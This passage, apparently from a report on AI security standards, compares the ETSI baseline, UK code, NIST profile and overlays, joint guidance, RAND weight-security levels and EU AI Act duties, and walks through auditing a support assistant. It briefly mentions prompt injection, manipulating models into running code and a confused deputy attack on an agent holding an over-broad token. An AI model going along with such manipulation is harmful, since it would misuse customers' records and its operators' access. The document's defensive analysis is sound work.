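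This reply depends on what kind of credentials the thieves stole, which Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI have not disclosed in enough detail. If the thieves used staff logins without MFA, the baselines would have worked in those cases and the objection would be stronger. The Cursor and METR thefts and the thefts from Google's map users did involve keys, so the reply doesn't rest only on the unknown cases.

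#### A gap in baselines generally

Most of the measures missing from the general baselines have little to do with AI. Any company with a cloud account can suffer LLMjacking, including one that has never used a model service and so has no reason to read guidance for AI services. Rules on where to store program keys, when to revoke them and how to cap spending would therefore do more good in the general baselines than in guidance for AI services.

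The remaining, smaller group of threats comes from machine learning itself, and includes prompt injection, poisoned training data and malicious model files. Baseline publishers have started to treat these separately. Horlyck said that agents' identities and prompt injection might need their own chapter in the Australian framework, and CIS (2026) has released a workbook that applies its existing controls to language models and agents. Recorded losses from these threats are still small compared with those from stolen keys, though that could change quickly if agents are given more permissions.

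A company with limited time should start with the baseline, because an intruder with an administrator's login can raise a spending limit, create new keys and switch off the alerts. It should then list every credential its programs hold, with an owner, an expiry date and a spending limit for each, since this addresses the largest losses that the baselines miss. Model-specific defences can usually wait until both are done, unless the company has an agent that can already move money or change customers' records, because an attacker can misuse such an agent without stealing a credential.

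## Security standards written for AI systems

Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have published security requirements specifically for AI. They cover several threats that the general baselines leave out, such as poisoned training data, but contain little about API keys. Most are voluntary, and the most detailed American ones are still drafts.

### The British code and the European standard

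Britain's NCSC published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* builds on these guidelines. The government consulted on a draft in 2024 and published the code in January 2025, along with an *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The code is voluntary, and no regulator checks who follows it.

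ETSI, a European standards body, then turned the code into a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which it adopted in December 2025. The standard's 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but the deadline did not bind companies. EVS's Estonian catalogue entry for the standard links it to no EU directive or regulation, so following it probably gives a company no formal standing under EU law. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* reports that the British government planned to update its code to match the standard.

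In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". The standard only recommends that they review the threat model regularly and include AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference. The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has almost the same wording. The standard also requires threat modelling to address any risk that arises when someone adds or changes a setting. Developers who find a threat they can't resolve must tell the operators, who must tell the users.

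The rules on access are more general. Companies must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires, and assess the risk of those permissions. They must also choose "appropriate measures" to secure APIs, models and data. A developer that offers an API to outsiders must protect it, for example with rate limits. The principles for design, development and deployment never mention API keys, expiry dates or rotation.

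Other provisions cover threats that the general baselines do not. Developers have to publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) for model components they share, so that recipients can detect tampered copies. They also have to manage the risk of unneeded functions. For example, an assistant that only answers typed questions might run on a model that also accepts images, which gives attackers another place to hide instructions.

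The support assistant's company has three roles under the standard. It is a developer because it fine-tuned a model, a system operator because it runs the service, and a data custodian because it controls the tickets. ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformance. A company will most likely undergo this assessment because a customer's contract requires it.

### NIST's profile and control overlays

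NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists security outcomes that any organisation might want. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework to AI. For each outcome, the profile proposes a priority from 1 (the highest) to 3 and notes what AI changes, with separate entries for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

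For securing AI systems, the draft gives priority 1 to identifying threats, managing credentials and least privilege. On threats, it warns that systems built on language models can sometimes run code, and that someone might manipulate them into doing so. On credentials, it advises giving AI systems "unique and traceable identities and credentials". It gives authentication priority 3 and comments that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

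Assessing critical suppliers before using them has a proposed priority of 3 for securing AI systems, again because standard practices apply. That looks too low after the incidents of October 2026. The methods may well be standard, but a company that worked through the list in order would assess its suppliers last, and Uber, Cursor and Notion all lost data through suppliers.

The profile is not final. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies must use instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026. The term also covers ordinary AI software. For example, one of the planned overlays in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is for software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance.

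An overlay selects controls from NIST's catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) outlined the first in a series of overlays for AI. It covers predictive AI and would suit the assistant's sorting model. A later one on generative AI would cover the managed model that writes the answers, and another would cover agents. NIST planned to publish a full draft of the first overlay by the middle of 2026, but in October the project's page still had only the January outline. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

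The outline assumes that an organisation already follows NIST's baseline for systems of moderate importance. The overlay would add threat modelling, which is not in that baseline, and developers would have to keep their understanding of the threats current up to deployment. Least privilege is in the baseline, and the outline explicitly extends it to services and AI agents. Organisations would only have to "consider" giving training pipelines, model services and monitoring agents separate identities, so an auditor couldn't fail a company that considered this and decided against it.

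US federal agencies must use NIST's control catalogue for their own systems, and their inspectors and auditors check that they do. The draft profile and the overlay outline are voluntary.

### The joint guidance

The finished American document is much shorter. The US National Security Agency published it in April 2024 with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), it is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, as most of the support assistant was.

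GBHackers (2024) reports that these organisations should require a comprehensive threat model from the developer. A small company has little chance of getting one from the developer of a frontier model, but it might get one from its inference platform, particularly if it asks before signing the contract.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is more specific than the ETSI standard about some secrets. It recommends encrypting model weights, outputs and logs, and keeping the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device that can use keys without revealing them. It also recommends phishing-resistant MFA, which Cyber Essentials does not require. Neither measure stops someone who has copied an API key from using it.

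The guidance is advisory, and nobody checks compliance. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* notes that it aligns with the US Cybersecurity Performance Goals. Many of the recommendations carry the number of the matching goal, so a company that has met the goals can see which recommendations it has already followed. The NSA and its partners have since published a sheet on the AI supply chain. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the sheet covers data, models and third-party services.

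### RAND's security levels

These documents all start from measures that a company should take. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the attacker instead. It defines five security levels by the strength of the attackers that a developer can probably stop from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
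|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

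The researchers identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the building. They set out measures for each security level, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. They concluded that no developer at the time could reach the fifth level without help from a government.

Developers have since used the levels in their own policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security at roughly RAND's second level for models that could give substantial help with biological or cyber attacks, and roughly the fourth level for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic adopted a related measure in May 2025, when it began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Weights are large files, so the limit gives defenders more time to stop a theft. At 10 megabytes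 a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take about 28 hours.

#### Different levels for different companies

The RAND levels don't apply to a company that only calls a model, because it holds no weights. Its main exposure is its data and its keys, and it can revoke a stolen key. A laboratory has no such remedy for stolen frontier weights, which a foreign state might spend many millions of dollars to get. Guards, isolated networks and vetted staff make sense for the laboratory but would waste the company's money.

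The support assistant is in between because the company owns the fine-tuned weights. In the threat model, losing them would cost the company $300,000. Even if they were worth that much to a thief, a group that spent $1 million stealing them would lose money, so RAND's second level seems about right.

An inference platform needs a higher security level than any of its customers. If 50 customers each store weights worth $300,000 there, one break-in could yield weights worth $15 million, which would justify a much larger operation by the attacker. The intruder at Fireworks AI reached unfinished weights from a limited number of customer accounts through one such break-in. A customer that judges the platform only by the value of its own model will therefore ask for too little security.

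AI agents may also make the RAND figures out of date. The attack on Perplexity showed how much an agent can attempt with little human effort. If agents now let one criminal do work that needed ten people in 2024, measures designed for the second level may stop fewer of the attackers they were meant to stop.

### Security duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes a binding security duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission enforces this duty and, since August 2026, has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

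A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can comply. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An earlier draft set RAND's third security level as the minimum. The final text omits that level but still bases security on the attackers to be stopped.

Under the code, providers should also keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and monitor access to them. Providers can use other measures that achieve the same goal. The security commitment ends once a provider publishes the weights, and it exempts models less capable than one already available for download.

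These duties fall on the developer of a hosted model, and the support assistant's company doesn't take them on by calling the model. Fine-tuning can turn a company into a provider, but the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training a sorting model on old tickets would use a tiny fraction of that. The Act has separate cybersecurity rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but a support assistant would not normally count as one.

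The duty for general-purpose models also concerns the model and its infrastructure, not customers' credentials. A developer could protect its weights perfectly while thieves ran up large bills with keys stolen from its customers.

### Auditing the support assistant

ETSI requires the company to do threat modelling when a changed setting creates new risks. The company clearly made such a change when it turned the assistant into an agent with a token that can change any customer's ticket. An auditor can ask for the release record and the dated versions of the threat model, then check that someone revised it before the release.

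The auditor can also compare the data-flow diagram with the network logs. If the logs show the application sending customers' questions to a monitoring company that isn't in the diagram, the threat model is out of date, even if it has a recent date on it.

Auditors would find it much harder to check whether the list of threats is complete. Analysts' lists vary widely, as the student teams' results showed, so an auditor can't judge a list just by reading it. The auditor could have a second team draw up its own list and then compare the two, but this would take days, and many companies would refuse to pay for it.

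The other requirement limits the assistant's permissions on other systems to those it needs for its function. The auditor can export the permissions of the application's cloud identity and compare them with the identity's logs. If the identity has 25 permissions and used six in the past 90 days, the company has to justify or remove the other 19. The auditor can also use that identity to try to open the bucket that holds the fine-tuned weights, and the attempt should fail.

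However, the company decides what the assistant's function is. If it wants the assistant to change tickets whenever staff ask, it can argue that the function requires a token that covers every ticket, which is what made the confused deputy attack possible. The company also has to assess the risk, so the auditor can at least ask for a written assessment that covers this attack.

The inference platform's API key could pass both checks even if it were three years old and had no spending limit, because it appears in the diagram and can only run the sorting model. An auditor might object that such a key is not an "appropriate measure" for securing an API, but the company might disagree, and nothing in the provision would settle the dispute.

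### Overlap, testing and evidence

There are arguably too many of these documents. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. Some of this overlap is harmless, because one good threat model can serve for the ETSI standard, the NIST profile and the joint guidance. Frequent revisions and differences in terminology cause more trouble.

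*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists consistent terminology and the profile's stability over time among the main themes participants raised. NIST is building its overlays on the 2025 edition of its catalogue of attacks on AI. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents. The overlays could therefore need revision before NIST finishes them.

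Standards for AI systems also overlap a lot with ordinary security. In the draft profile's column on securing AI systems, five of the ten outcomes for risk assessment and four of the six for identity and access carry the comment that standard cybersecurity practices apply. This is better than inventing new rules for old problems, but a company that then turns to its general baseline may find nothing there on API keys. NIST's full control catalogue is more useful here because control IA-5 covers replacing credentials after a period the organisation chooses.

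Vague wording makes the requirements hard to test. The UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that respondents to the British consultation had asked for more detail on how to implement the code. The implementation guide and ETSI's assessment specification partly address this. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a code that covers both two-person start-ups and frontier laboratories, but it is harder to justify for program credentials, because even a start-up can give each key an owner and an expiry date.

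The weakest part of the case for the standards is the evidence that they reduce harm. In the consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle in the draft, but these figures measure only the opinions of people who chose to respond. Nobody could have measured much else yet, because ETSI adopted its standard only a year ago and NIST's documents are drafts. Cyber Essentials does have a figure for insurance claims, though a flawed one, and an insurer could collect the same data for companies that adopt the ETSI standard.

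The best argument for a common minimum standard is that an AI service depends on several companies. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. ETSI is promoting its own standard, but the practical benefit is clear. If an inference platform has 500 customers and each sends a security questionnaire that takes four hours to answer, the platform needs 2,000 hours to answer them all. One assessment against a shared standard could replace most of the questionnaires, and small customers who would never have sent one could read the result.

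That is enough to justify using the ETSI standard when choosing suppliers, even without evidence of its outcomes, because most small companies would otherwise ask suppliers nothing. Even if the platform has a certificate of conformance, its contract with the support assistant's company should include a few terms that anyone can check, such as a spending limit on each key, deletion of customers' questions after 30 days, and notice of a suspected breach within 24 hours.
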